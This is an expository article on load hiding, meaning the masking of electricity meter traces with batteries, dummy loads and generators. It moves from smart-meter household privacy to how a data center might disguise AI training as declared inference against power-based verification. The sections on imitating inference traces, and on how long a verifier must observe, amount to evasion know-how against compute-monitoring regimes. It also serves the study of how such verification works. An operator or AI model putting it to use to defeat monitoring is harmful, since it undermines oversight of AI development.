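# Load hiding: masking power profiles with batteries, storage and dummy loads

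## What a power meter sees and how the load behind it can be disguised

Load hiding means changing the power that flows through an electricity meter so that the readings reveal less about the equipment behind it. A battery can charge or discharge, a machine can run only to consume power, or an on-site generator can take over part of the supply. The meter stays accurate in each case. Engineers developed the idea to protect household privacy from smart meters. It now also matters for AI data centers, because researchers have proposed using power readings as evidence of what the computers inside are doing. The load is the power the equipment itself uses over time, and the meter trace is the series of readings an observer gets.

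An electric kettle in a British home draws about 2.7 kilowatts and is on for less than 1% of the time, so it appears in the trace as tall, narrow blocks. In *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, Ombiro (2026) trained software to detect five appliances from whole-house readings taken about every eight seconds, using a dataset of 20 UK homes. The kettle scored best of the five. Even in homes that had supplied training data, however, the best model detected only 45% of the readings during which a kettle was on, and 78% of the readings it flagged were correct. In homes that were new to the software, the weighted average score over all five appliances fell from 0.55 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect.

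Even coarse data can show that everyone is out, because the fridge keeps cycling and devices on standby keep drawing power, but nobody is using the kettle or the oven. *Smart Meter Data Privacy*, a survey by Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2020), lists presence at home among the things that even infrequent readings can reveal, along with illness, disability and religious belief. It also mentions data centers, whose power profiles can show competitors how business is going.

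More recently, people who want to check AI developers have become interested in data center power meters. Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters on large amounts of data; inference means running the finished model to answer requests. If an agreement restricted large training runs, an outside party, the verifier, would need a way to tell whether a site that declares inference is in fact training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, favour a meter on the site's supply cable because the chips' activity logs come from hardware that the operator controls. A large training run makes the site's power rise and fall about once a second, and their detector, which they tested on simulated traces, looks for that oscillation. They note that a store of energy large enough to flatten the load would erase any signature a passive meter could detect,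 but they do not model such a store.

### Power, energy and the balance at the meter

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, measured in watts, kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW). Energy accumulates over time, so a 1 kW load running for one hour uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh). For a load that varies, energy is the area under the power curve, which equals average power times duration. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) computes the energy of AI jobs this way.

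Power and energy can rank appliances in opposite order. A typical fridge in Ombiro's data draws 94 W while it runs, about a thirtieth of a kettle's power, so the kettle stands out in the trace. But the fridge runs for a third of the day and uses roughly 0.76 kWh, against 0.46 kWh for the kettle, so it costs more to run.

Household meters typically report the energy used in each interval, which gives only the average power over that interval. Longer intervals therefore show less detail. A 2.7 kW kettle that boils for three minutes uses 0.135 kWh. Readings taken every second show a clear 2.7 kW step, but a half-hourly reading shows only a 0.27 kW rise in the average, which many other combinations of appliances could cause. Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with Ireland's half-hourly meters in *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic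 Smart Meter Data*. Appliance events are visible in data sampled every one to six seconds, but a kettle can start and finish within a single Irish reading. Similarly, if a data center's load fluctuates in a cycle of exactly one second, a meter that averages over a full second won't show the fluctuation.

At every moment, the following balance holds:

meter reading = load + dummy load + charging − discharging − on-site generation

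or, in symbols,

$$Y_t = X_t + D_t + C_t - R_t - G_t$$

where $Y_t$ is the meter reading and $X_t$ the load at time $t$. $D_t$ is the dummy load, meaning equipment or computation that runs only to use power. $C_t$ and $R_t$ are the rates at which a store takes energy in and releases it, and $G_t$ is the output of any generator on the site. A store is any device that takes in energy and gives it back later, such as a battery or a capacitor. Everything on the right-hand side sits behind the meter, on the customer's side, and reaches the observer only through the single number $Y_t$.

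Suppose a home uses a steady 0.3 kW and someone boils a kettle for three minutes, raising the load to 3.0 kW. If a battery supplies 2.0 kW during the boil, the meter reads 1.0 kW. If the battery then recharges at 0.7 kW, the meter stays at 1.0 kW for about nine more minutes, so it shows a low plateau instead of a three-minute spike.

A store is limited separately by its power rating and its energy capacity. The power rating is how fast it can charge or discharge, in watts. In the kettle example, a battery that could deliver only 1 kW would leave the meter at 2 kW during the boil, however much energy it held. The energy capacity is how much energy the store can hold, in watt-hours. The boil needs 0.1 kWh from the battery, so a 0.05 kWh battery would run empty halfway through, even if it could deliver enough power.

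Losses come on top. If a fraction $\eta_c$ of the energy survives charging and a fraction $\eta_d$ survives discharging, the stored energy $B_t$ changes over a short time $\Delta t$ as

$$B_{t+\Delta t} = B_t + \left(\eta_c C_t - \frac{R_t}{\eta_d}\right)\Delta t$$

with $B_t$ always between zero and the energy capacity, and $C_t$ and $R_t$ each within the power rating. Giaconi and colleagues use the same bookkeeping for a home battery and treat losses as an optional refinement. For equipment that runs all day they are hard to ignore. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put the conversion losses at 2–4% for a data center's uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed unit between the grid and the servers.

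Over a long enough period, a store ends up about as full as it began, so its charging and discharging cancel apart from losses. In any load-hiding scheme, the average meter reading over that period therefore equals the average load, plus the average dummy load, plus the store's average losses, minus the average generation. A store can change when energy crosses the meter, but it can't reduce the total, and its losses increase it slightly.

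### Three means and three aims

The balance allows three ways to change the trace without changing the load. A store moves consumption in time, a dummy load can only add to the reading, and on-site generation can only subtract from it. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of dummy load on real chips, and a store only in simulation, in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. One form is software that starts throwaway matrix multiplications on a chip whenever its real activity drops, and the other is a feature of newer NVIDIA chips that holds power above a programmable floor. Both waste energy. Storage in the server racks wastes far less but takes up space and costs more to install.

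They are meant to smooth power swings enough to keep them within the grid operator's limits. Smoothing is a weaker aim than hiding, because a trace can stay within those limits and still show a recognisable cycle.

Load hiding can have three aims. Flattening makes the meter trace constant or nearly constant. Adding randomness makes the trace fluctuate in ways unrelated to the load, so an observer cannot tell which steps are real. Imitation makes one workload's trace look like another's. According to Giaconi and colleagues, a completely flat or completely random trace would defeat appliance detection, but producing either would take a very large battery, a powerful generator or the purchase of more energy than the home needs. Even a perfectly flat trace reveals average consumption.

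The right aim depends on what the observer expects to see. A household mostly wants to reveal less, so a flat power trace serves it well. An operator who has declared that its workload is inference needs to imitate an inference load, because inference does not produce a flat trace and a verifier would reasonably ask about one. How close the imitation must be depends on leakage, the information about the real load that remains in the trace.

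Any of these methods can serve any of the aims. For example, the same battery can flatten a power profile, randomise it or make it imitate another, depending on the rule that controls it. How well the rule works is limited by how well the upcoming load can be predicted. In a home, that means predicting things like when someone will switch on a kettle. Data center operators can anticipate power transitions during training more easily because, as Mughees and colleagues point out, the software schedule sets them.

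Two related techniques fall outside load hiding. One alters the data, for instance by adding noise to the readings before they leave the meter. Giaconi and colleagues note that an eavesdropper can get around this with a separate probe outside the home, whereas a battery changes the current itself. The same applies to a verifier who owns the meter. The other technique rearranges the work, by delaying the washing machine or varying the rhythm of a training run, which changes the load $X_t$ instead of masking it.

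### Why training has a beat and inference follows demand

A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips. In each iteration, every chip runs its own portion of a batch of data forward through the model, then works backward to compute gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change. The chips then exchange and combine their gradients so that every copy of the model gets the same update. No chip can start the next iteration until the exchange is complete.

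A chip runs near its maximum rated power during the arithmetic and falls back towards idle during the exchange. Because all the chips do this in step, their swings add up to the training cycle instead of cancelling. In the trace Choukse and colleagues published from a production job, the variation is concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Programmers can overlap some of the communication with computation, but most runs keep a substantial pause at the end of each iteration.

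Power also dips on a slower cycle, because a run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state that protects against failures, and computation largely stops during the save. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, measured power ten times a second on machines with four chips and recorded small computing steps within iterations, and iterations between checkpoints. Their runs were fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so they are better evidence for the shape of the pattern than for its size at a large site.

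During inference, each request begins with a short burst of intense computation while the model processes the prompt, followed by a longer stretch at lower power while it generates the answer piece by piece. Requests arrive whenever users send them. Kimpson and colleagues argue that modern serving software, by adding and removing requests at every step, spreads the fluctuations over a broad band of frequencies with no single dominant one.

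Over hours, the power trace follows user demand. Vercellino and colleagues measured a four-chip machine whose average power rose with the rate of requests until it levelled off at about 2.8 kW, near 25 prompts per second. They then simulated a 1 MW inference site using published traffic patterns from Microsoft's cloud. The site's power rose after 9 in the morning, fell after 10 at night and was lower at weekends, though the daily pattern faded when the site was close to full capacity.

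When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of inference requests in progress on a single machine, the requests started and finished together, and the power repeated with a regular period. Uptime Institute's claim that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training, made in its data center industry briefing *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), is therefore too strong for a single machine. It fits a whole site better, as long as nothing keeps the servers in step. The combined fluctuation of $M$ independent servers grows only with $\sqrt{M}$ while their consumption grows with $M$, so a hundred servers show a tenth of the relative ripple of one. Training fluctuations do not average out this way because the chips are synchronised on purpose.

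### A model of the cycle and an example facility

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, turned the training cycle into a model for studying the grid. Iteration $i$ lasts

$$T_i = \frac{1}{f_0(1+\xi_i)}$$

where $f_0$ is the run's base frequency and $\xi_i$ is a small random deviation. Power stays high for part of the iteration and lower for the rest, with random variation in both levels. The table sets their values beside those of an invented site, the example facility, which serves for worked examples.

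| Quantity | Ko and Zhu's training model | Example facility |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per second | 0.5 to 1.5, constant within a run | 1 |
| Random deviation $\xi_i$ (standard deviation) | 0.1 | none |
| Share of the cycle at high power | 55% to 80% | 70% |
| Average drop in the low phase | 30% | 30% |
| Noise within a phase | 2–5% (high), 1–3% (low) | none |

Ko and Zhu took their values from published characterisations, such as profiling studies of individual chips and reports of grid oscillations near 1 Hz, rather than from a metered facility, because measurements from the newest data centers were not public. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta reviewed the resulting traces and found them consistent with experience. The 30% drop is probably the least reliable value, because Choukse and colleagues describe chips falling close to idle power during communication, which would be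 a larger drop.

Ko and Zhu left out inference because, they argued, it is intermittent and runs on separate, smaller installations. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference, with an average of half the peak power and no fixed frequency. They chose the size of the fluctuations themselves.

The example facility loosely follows these models, and its figures are illustrative. During training, it alternates between 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and 70 MW for 0.3 seconds, averaging 91 MW. When it serves users, it averages 50 MW and varies smoothly between 35 and 65 MW over the day, with a standard deviation of about 21% of the mean. That is near the low end of the 20% to 28% range for Vercellino and colleagues' simulated site, which includes weekly and seasonal changes.

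The facility uses 2,184 MWh a day when training or 1,200 MWh a day when running inference. Energy storage could smooth out the one-second fluctuation in power, but not the daily difference of 984 MWh, which averages 41 MW. For full-scale training to average 50 MW at the meter, on-site generators would have to supply those 41 MW.

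## When two power profiles count as indistinguishable

Even if a disguised training site matched the average power of its declared inference load, an observer could still compare every other feature of the trace. Whether two profiles count as indistinguishable depends on what the observer knows, how long they watch and how many mistakes they will accept. Researchers have proposed several measures of indistinguishability, and the same trace can score well on some and badly on others.

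### The best an observer can do

Suppose a verifier must decide from a power trace whether a site is running its declared inference or disguised training. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the probability distributions over traces in the two cases. The verifier can raise a false alarm by flagging an honest site, or miss a dishonest one by clearing it. Flagging more readily reduces misses but causes more false alarms. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) builds on the trade-off function, which gives the lowest miss rate any test can achieve at each false-alarm rate. This function fully describes how hard the two cases are to tell apart.

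Total variation distance condenses the curve into one number:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P_0(y)-P_1(y)|$$

For the best possible test, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to $1-\mathrm{TV}$. At a distance of 0, the observer can do no better than guess, and at a distance of 1, the best test is never wrong.

Suppose the verifier records only whether power rose or fell over each five-minute window. Power rises in 50% of windows under inference and in 57% under disguised training, so the distance for one window is 0.07. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, a verifier who sees a single window will be wrong at least 46.5% of the time.

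Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more useful for long observations:

$$D(P_0\|P_1)=\sum_y P_0(y)\ln\frac{P_0(y)}{P_1(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ is the average evidence per window in favour of inference when the site really is running inference. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the example, $D$ is almost exactly 0.01 nats. If the verifier holds the false-alarm rate fixed and watches $n$ independent windows, the lowest achievable miss rate shrinks roughly as $e^{-nD}$ (the Chernoff–Stein lemma).

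Li, Oechtering and Gündüz (2018), in *Privacy against a Hypothesis Testing Adversary*, applied this view to smart meters. Their energy manager may alter the load within a budget, and their observer knows the statistics of both cases and the manager's rule. They assumed this much knowledge so that the privacy guarantee would not depend on what a real observer knows. The manager's best long-run strategy is to make the KL divergence per reading as small as the budget allows. They also found that a manager that remembers past readings but doesn't know which case is true can, in the long run, hide which case is true at least as well as one that knows but has no memory.

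### Average leakage and rare events

For a household, which has no declared workload to match, the usual measure of leakage is the mutual information between load and trace:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X|Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the entropy of the load, or the observer's uncertainty about it before seeing the trace, and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the total leakage over $n$ readings by $n$ gives the leakage rate in bits per reading. *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery* (2015) uses this rate as the quantity to minimise for a battery of a given size.

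If the mutual information is zero, the load and the trace are independent, so no software can ever extract anything about the load from the trace. But this guarantee covers only what $X$ includes. If the example facility flattens its training load to a constant 91 MW, the trace leaks nothing about the timing of the training cycle, but it still shows that the facility is not just running the declared inference, which never draws more than 65 MW. To capture this, $X$ has to include the type of workload as well as its fluctuations.

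When mutual information is above zero, it measures average leakage. *Universal Mutual Information Privacy Guarantees for Smart Meters* (2019) relates it to an observer who keeps updating a probability forecast of the load and receives a logarithmic penalty for errors. The average can be small even when the trace fully reveals a rare event. Suppose a site runs a secret test on one day in 1,000, and the trace reveals each test with certainty. The leakage is only 0.011 bits per day, because on most days the observer learns almost nothing. If the secret were instead a fair coin toss each day, the same leakage would let an observer guess right about 56% of the time.

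*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) criticised mutual information on these grounds, using an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. In the example, two systems each hold a secret of 64 random bits. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while the second always reveals the first nine bits. Measured by mutual information, the first system is slightly safer, because it leaks 8.2 bits against 9. Yet an observer of the first system can guess the entire secret at least one time in eight, while an observer of the second can do so only about once in 36 quadrillion attempts.

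Their alternative is maximal leakage. If it is $\ell$ bits, seeing the trace multiplies the chance of correctly guessing any feature of the secret by at most $2^\ell$. It is about 61 bits for the first system and 9 for the second, which ranks them correctly. But maximal leakage averages over the possible traces, and Issa and colleagues assume a designer who tolerates exposures that are rare enough. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes a stricter variant that measures the leakage from each outcome separately. By that standard, a trace that exposes the secret test leaks about 10 bits.

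### Differential privacy and Fisher information

Differential privacy limits how much a small change in the load can alter the probabilities of the trace. For any two "neighbouring" loads $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of traces, it requires

$$P(Y\in S\mid x)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(Y\in S\mid x')+\delta$$

*Privacy Measures and Storage Technologies for Battery-Based Load Hiding* (Arzamasov, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for homes in which neighbouring loads differ in the consumption of one appliance. If $\delta=0$, any trace that is possible with the appliance is also possible without it, so no trace can prove that the appliance was used. A real battery can't guarantee this, because it will sometimes be full or empty when the noise requires it to charge or discharge. A positive $\delta$ allows for those exceptions.

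The definition translates directly into error rates, a connection that *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) uses to explain the guarantee. For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) gives the exact limits:

$$\alpha+e^{\varepsilon}\beta\ge 1-\delta,\qquad e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\beta\ge 1-\delta$$

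If $\delta$ is negligible, an observer whose two error rates are equal must be wrong at least 47.5% of the time at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 27% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.7% at $\varepsilon=5$.

Much depends on the choice of neighbours, because noise that hides one job may do little to hide what the whole site is doing. Suppose the example facility adds enough noise to protect any single 1 MW job at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Its training and inference loads differ by 41 MW on average, equivalent to 41 such jobs, so the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon=4.1$ for a change of that size. The observer's error rate could then be as low as 1.6%.

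Fisher information measures how much the probabilities of different traces change when the load changes slightly. Its inverse, the Cramér–Rao bound, is a lower limit on the squared error of any unbiased estimate of the load from the trace, meaning one that is right on average whatever the true load. If random noise with a standard deviation of 10 MW hides a steady load, the typical error of an unbiased estimate from one reading is at least 10 MW. An observer who already knows that the load is either 50 or 91 MW doesn't need an unbiased estimate. They can check whether the reading is above 70.5 MW, and they will be right 98% of the time.

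### Scores from a particular classifier

The most direct test is to run recognition software on the masked trace and measure how much its accuracy drops. Classification accuracy loss, one of the measures in Arzamasov and colleagues' overview, divides this drop by the software's original advantage over always guessing the most common answer. If accuracy falls from 95% to 55% and such guessing would be right 50% of the time, the loss is 40/45, or 89%.

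Such a score is easy to understand, but it is evidence only about that classifier. In the earlier example of a kettle masked by a battery, software trained to find tall, narrow blocks would miss every boil. Someone who knew about the battery could retrain the software to look for low, twelve-minute plateaus and find the kettle again. Giaconi and colleagues make the same point about methods that merely smooth out the sudden steps detectors look for: these methods protect only against the attacks they were built to counter.

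If any test, such as a classifier, reliably separates two workloads, they are distinguishable, and the test's error rates put a lower limit on the total variation distance. Failure to separate them is less conclusive because it sets no upper limit on that distance.

### How the measures compare in practice

The choice of measure can determine which load-hiding method looks best. Arzamasov and colleagues tested five battery algorithms, in seven versions altogether, on 37 household load profiles with four batteries and 25 measures, producing 25,900 results. Nearly every algorithm ranked first under some measure or load profile and last under another. One algorithm, which alternately fills and empties the battery, ranked second of seven on the coefficient of determination but last when the researchers applied the same measure to the changes between readings.

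Some measures share a name with those above but measure something different. Researchers on household privacy often compute KL divergence between the overall distribution of load values and that of trace values. If someone replaced today's trace with a random day from last year, the two distributions could match exactly, and this version of KL would indicate no privacy even though the trace contained nothing about today. In the two-way test, KL compares the traces of two workloads with each other, so the operator wants a match.

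Arzamasov and Böhm (2024), in *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding*, then tested the measures themselves. They used 50 four-week load profiles from an Irish dataset with half-hourly readings and 50 one-day profiles of apartments with a reading every minute. They set seven requirements for the 25 measures. Three required reported privacy to rise as they added more noise to the load, interpolated more of its readings or compressed it further. A fourth required symmetry between load and trace. The rest required pure noise to score as the best privacy, whatever its amplitude, and an unaltered load as the worst.

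Only five measures met at least six of the requirements on the Irish data: two versions of the coefficient of determination, two of mutual information, and conditional entropy ($H(X|Y)$ in the formula above). Of these, only conditional entropy and the simpler version of mutual information consistently agreed on which traces were more private.

Arzamasov and Böhm invented a home to see which measures could detect a known secret. Its four devices run one at a time for six hours each, and each draws a random power within its own band (0–1, 1–2, 2–3 or 3–4). The researchers then generated traces using four rules.

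| Rule for the trace | Coefficient of determination | Mutual information (bits) | Mutual information by segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: random value from the whole range | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B: random value from the active device's band | 0.88 | 2 | 0.01 |
| C: as B, with the bands of devices 2 and 4 swapped | 0.07 | 2 | 0.01 |
| D: as B, with a different swap | 0.51 | 2 | 0.01 |

Rule A hides which device is on. The other three rules reveal it to anyone who knows the rule, and their mutual information is 2 bits, exactly enough to identify one device out of four. The coefficient of determination measures how well a straight line relates load to trace, so the simple swap in rule C reduces it almost to zero. The version in the last column divides the day into segments, here one per device, so it uses the information that is supposed to be hidden. As a result, it ranks rule A as the leakiest,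 although A is the only rule that hides which device is on.

Arzamasov and Böhm concluded that simple mutual information was the best measure for hiding appliance use. That is a reasonable conclusion from this test, but the measure treats readings as independent draws and so ignores their order. If a store delayed all consumption by one reading, and the load varied randomly from one reading to the next, simple mutual information would be zero even though the trace would contain the whole load one step late. This is a serious gap for data centers, where much of the evidence is in the rhythm of the load.

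Estimating mutual information is also difficult. On the Irish data, the median estimate rose from 0.05 to 0.32 when Arzamasov and Böhm sorted the readings into 40 bins instead of 10. A method based on nearest neighbours was more accurate on artificial data whose true mutual information was known, but on real data it gave negative values, which are impossible for mutual information, in 5–10% of cases. A published leakage figure therefore means little unless it comes with the estimation method.

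### Why observation time matters

Small leaks add up over many readings, so a trace that leaks 0.001 bits per reading can leak up to 86 bits in a day at one reading a second. Differential privacy weakens in a similar way. Simply adding the $\varepsilon$ values for 690 windows with $\varepsilon=0.01$ each gives a combined guarantee of only $\varepsilon=6.9$.

For the two-way test, take the earlier case, in which each five-minute window yields 0.01 nats. To bring the chance of a miss down to 1 in 1,000, the verifier needs

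$$e^{-0.01n}=0.001,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 1000}{0.01}\approx 690$$

Over 690 windows, or about 58 hours of observation, power would rise in about 345 windows under inference and 393 under disguised training, with a typical random deviation of 13 either way. The difference is hard to miss over that many windows, though it is nearly invisible in a single one.

The formula gives only the leading-order rate, and it leaves out the cost of keeping false alarms low. If the evidence follows a bell curve, the trade-off function is

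$$\beta=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\right),\qquad \mu=\sqrt{2nD}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression for $\beta$ comes from *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), and the value of $\mu$ follows from adding up independent windows. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 690 windows leave a miss rate of about 2%. Getting to 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,120 windows, or 93 hours. If the verifier accepts only one false alarm in 1,000 as well, it takes about 1,910 windows, or more than six days.

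All these figures assume that the windows are independent, but real windows share the same run, the same equipment and often the same background load. If the twelve windows in an hour simply repeated one another, the verifier would need 690 hours (about 29 days) instead of 690 windows.

A disturbance that persists throughout the observation makes detection harder, because waiting doesn't average it out. Suppose an unknown offset at the site gives every pair of windows a correlation of 0.01. In the bell-curve model with 5% false alarms, the miss rate then never falls below about 59%, however long the verifier watches. For this reason, Kimpson and colleagues kept the rhythm and background of each simulated run fixed for a day. Under one hiding strategy, their detector missed 73% of five-minute windows but caught 87% of runs within a day. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average,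 so more time would not have helped.

Dependence between windows can also help the verifier. If an operator repeatedly imitated the same recorded day of inference, each window would look authentic by itself, but two identical days in a row would reveal the imitation.

### Hiding training and passing for inference

An operator can try to make a power trace that doesn't look like training, or one that looks like the declared workload. To avoid looking like training, the operator only has to remove the features that a training detector searches for, such as the one-second cycle. A constant draw of 91 MW would do that. To look like the declared workload, the trace has to match it in every respect that the verifier can measure, including its average, daily swing and random fluctuations.

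The second demand is much stricter. In the two-way test, the distribution of the disguised trace over the whole observation period must be close to $P_0$. If the total variation distance is at most 0.05, the two error rates of any test, including one not yet invented, add up to at least 95%. Removing the known signs of training doesn't guarantee this. For example, a flat trace with the right average can still be distinguished from inference because it lacks the daily swing.

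The match has to include rare events. Suppose a genuine inference site has a brief outage in one window out of 1,000, and the disguised site never does. For a single window, the total variation distance is only 0.001. But after 3,000 windows, or about ten days, a genuine site has a 95% chance of at least one outage. A verifier who flags every site without one would wrongly flag 5% of genuine sites and never miss the disguised site.

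In practice, the verifier doesn't know $P_0$ exactly. Kimpson and colleagues start by assuming that the site is running its declared workload, and they set their alarm threshold using simulated inference. They say a real verifier would need either traces known to be free of training or artificial traces derived from the observed one. If honest sites vary widely, the verifier has to tolerate that variation to avoid false alarms, so an imitation only needs to fall within it.

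## Flattening a household's load with a battery

Most designs for home batteries try to keep the meter trace flat. But an affordable battery fills up or runs out long before the day is over, and the control rules differ mainly in how they handle that.

### Holding the last reading

An early rule comes from Kalogridis, Efthymiou and colleagues (2010), in *Privacy for Smart Meters*, and later papers call it best effort. At each reading, the controller takes these steps:

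1. Compare the load with the previous meter reading.
2. If the load is higher, discharge the battery to cover the difference. If it is lower, charge the battery with the difference.
3. If the battery is too full, too empty or too weak for that, charge or discharge as far as possible and let the meter show the rest.

The rule needs no forecast and no record of the household's habits. Arzamasov and colleagues also tested a variant that stops masking at step 3, so the meter shows the entire load. Kalogridis, Cepeda and colleagues (2011), in *ElecPrivacy*, aimed to protect only a chosen set of consumption events, which should require less of the battery.

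### Aiming for a steady target

Best effort holds whatever level the meter happened to show last, even if the battery can't sustain it. McLaughlin, McDaniel and Aiello (2011), in *Protecting Consumer Privacy from Electric Load Monitoring*, used a target that adapts to the home's average load, and added two fallback states. They called the method non-intrusive load leveling. It works like this:

1. Normally, charge or discharge so that the meter stays at the target.
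2. If the battery falls to its lower limit (20% of capacity) while the load is above the target, switch to low recovery. Hold the meter at the battery's maximum charging rate until the battery is 80% full.
3. If the battery reaches its upper limit (90%) while the load is below the target, switch to high recovery. Hold the meter slightly below the load, so that the battery slowly drains, and return to normal when the load rises well above that level.
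4. At each switch to recovery, move the target halfway towards the home's average load since the last recovery.

Low recovery still hides loads smaller than the maximum charging rate, because the battery absorbs whatever the appliances leave over.

### When the real load reappears

Suppose a meter takes a reading every six minutes, so 1 kW over one reading is 0.1 kWh. A home uses a steady 0.5 kW, and a 2 kW heater runs during readings 2 and 3. The battery holds 0.4 kWh, can charge or discharge at up to 2 kW, starts half full and loses no energy. To keep the numbers round, the battery may run completely empty or full, low recovery ends at 75%, and the leveling target starts at 0.5 kW.

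| Reading | Load (kW) | Best effort: meter (kW) | Best effort: stored (kWh) | Leveling: meter (kW) | Leveling: stored (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
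| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.39 |

Both rules hide the heater for one reading, which empties the battery. At reading 3, the meter shows the true load of 2.5 kW. After the heater switches off, best effort holds the meter at 2.5 kW until the battery is full. The meter then drops to the true load again at reading 6.

An observer who works out that the battery was empty after reading 3 and full after reading 6 can calculate how much electricity the home used in between. The meter recorded 0.55 kWh over readings 4 to 6, and 0.40 kWh of that went into the battery. The home therefore used 0.15 kWh, an average of 0.5 kW, so the heater must have been off, although the meter read 2.5 kW for most of that time.

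Under load leveling, the heater pushes the controller into low recovery at reading 3. The average load so far was 1.5 kW, so the target moves from 0.5 to 1.0 kW. From reading 4, the meter stays at 2.0 kW while the battery recharges, then drops to the new target and stays there until the battery is full. At reading 8, high recovery sets the meter just below the true load. The trace has more steps than under best effort, and fewer of them match appliance activity. But someone who knows the rule can infer the battery's state from the meter levels.

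### Four homes and a 6 kWh battery

McLaughlin and colleagues simulated load leveling with 29 to 61 days of one-second data from each of four homes in the northeastern United States. The lead-acid battery held about 6 kWh (50 amp-hours at 120 volts) and could discharge at up to 60 amps, or 7.2 kW. They modeled its voltage and internal resistance in detail because a simpler battery model would have given inaccurate results for the method.

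The number of changes in the trace fell by 91% to 94%. Appliance detectors of the time looked for pairs of equal steps up and down. Only 1.1 to 5.9 genuine pairs a day remained in the headline count, which excludes steps below 60 watts, about the power of a light bulb. With those steps included, the four homes showed roughly 90 to 260 genuine pairs a day. McLaughlin and colleagues argued that a battery could easily produce decoy steps this small, but the controller they simulated did not produce them.

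Low recovery took up only 7% to 9% of the time but accounted for 24% to 57% of the genuine changes that got through. A burst of changes therefore suggests that the battery is low, and an observer can track the battery's state from then on. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledged that a detector designed with load leveling in mind would almost certainly recover more than the ones they considered, but they did not say how much more.

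The battery was estimated to cost about $1,000 and last one or two years. Under three time-of-use tariffs, which charge more at busy hours, it cut bills by between $2.49 and $18.67 a month. Even the largest saving comes to only $224 a year, so the household would lose money overall in exchange for privacy.

### Stepping, and the attack it was meant to stop

The load can also show in the meter readings while the battery still has energy, if its power rating is too low. Suppose a 2 kW battery is holding the meter at 0.5 kW when the load rises to 3.5 kW. The battery can cover only 2 kW, so the meter rises to 1.5 kW. If another appliance then adds 1 kW, the meter also rises by 1 kW, because the battery is already at its limit. An observer who knows the rating can add 2 kW to each of these readings to get the whole load.

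This weakness affects both best effort and load leveling. Man, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Thwarting Nonintrusive Occupancy Detection Attacks from Smart Meters*, describe an attack that precisely recovers load changes from leveled traces. The stepping rules of Yang, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing private data disclosures in the smart grid*, were a response to it. If $\beta$ is the battery's maximum charging and discharging rate, the meter reading is always a multiple of $\beta$:

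$$Y_t=\left\lceil \frac{X_t}{\beta}\right\rceil\beta \quad\text{(charging)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y_t=\left\lfloor \frac{X_t}{\beta}\right\rfloor\beta \quad\text{(discharging)}$$

The brackets mean rounding up and down. With $\beta=2$ kW, loads of 2.5 and 3.5 kW both give a reading of either 2 or 4 kW, so the step between them disappears.

The stepping rules differ in how they choose between the two levels. Lazy stepping stays at the same reading for as long as it can. Lazy charging fills the battery completely, then empties it completely, which reduces the number of charging cycles. Random charging chooses at random at each reading, and is more likely to discharge the battery when it is fuller.

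The timing of the steps still carries information about the load after this irreversible rounding. Sun, Lampe and Wong therefore go too far in *Combining Electric Vehicle and Rechargeable Battery for Household Load Hiding* when they say that the rounding eliminates the possibility of recovering the load profile. With the 0.4 kWh battery from the worked example, lazy charging and a steady load of 0.5 kW, the meter shows 2 kW for 16 minutes while the battery fills, then zero for 48 minutes while it empties. With a load of 1 kW, each phase lasts 24 minutes. An observer who times the phases can work out the average load without identifying any appliance.

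### Hiding whether anyone is home

Average load matters because it is a good guide to whether anyone is home. Occupied homes tend to use more power, and their consumption varies more. Man and colleagues describe one detector that computes the mean, standard deviation and range of power over 15-minute periods. It marks a period as occupied if any of these exceeds a threshold, and fills in gaps of up to an hour.

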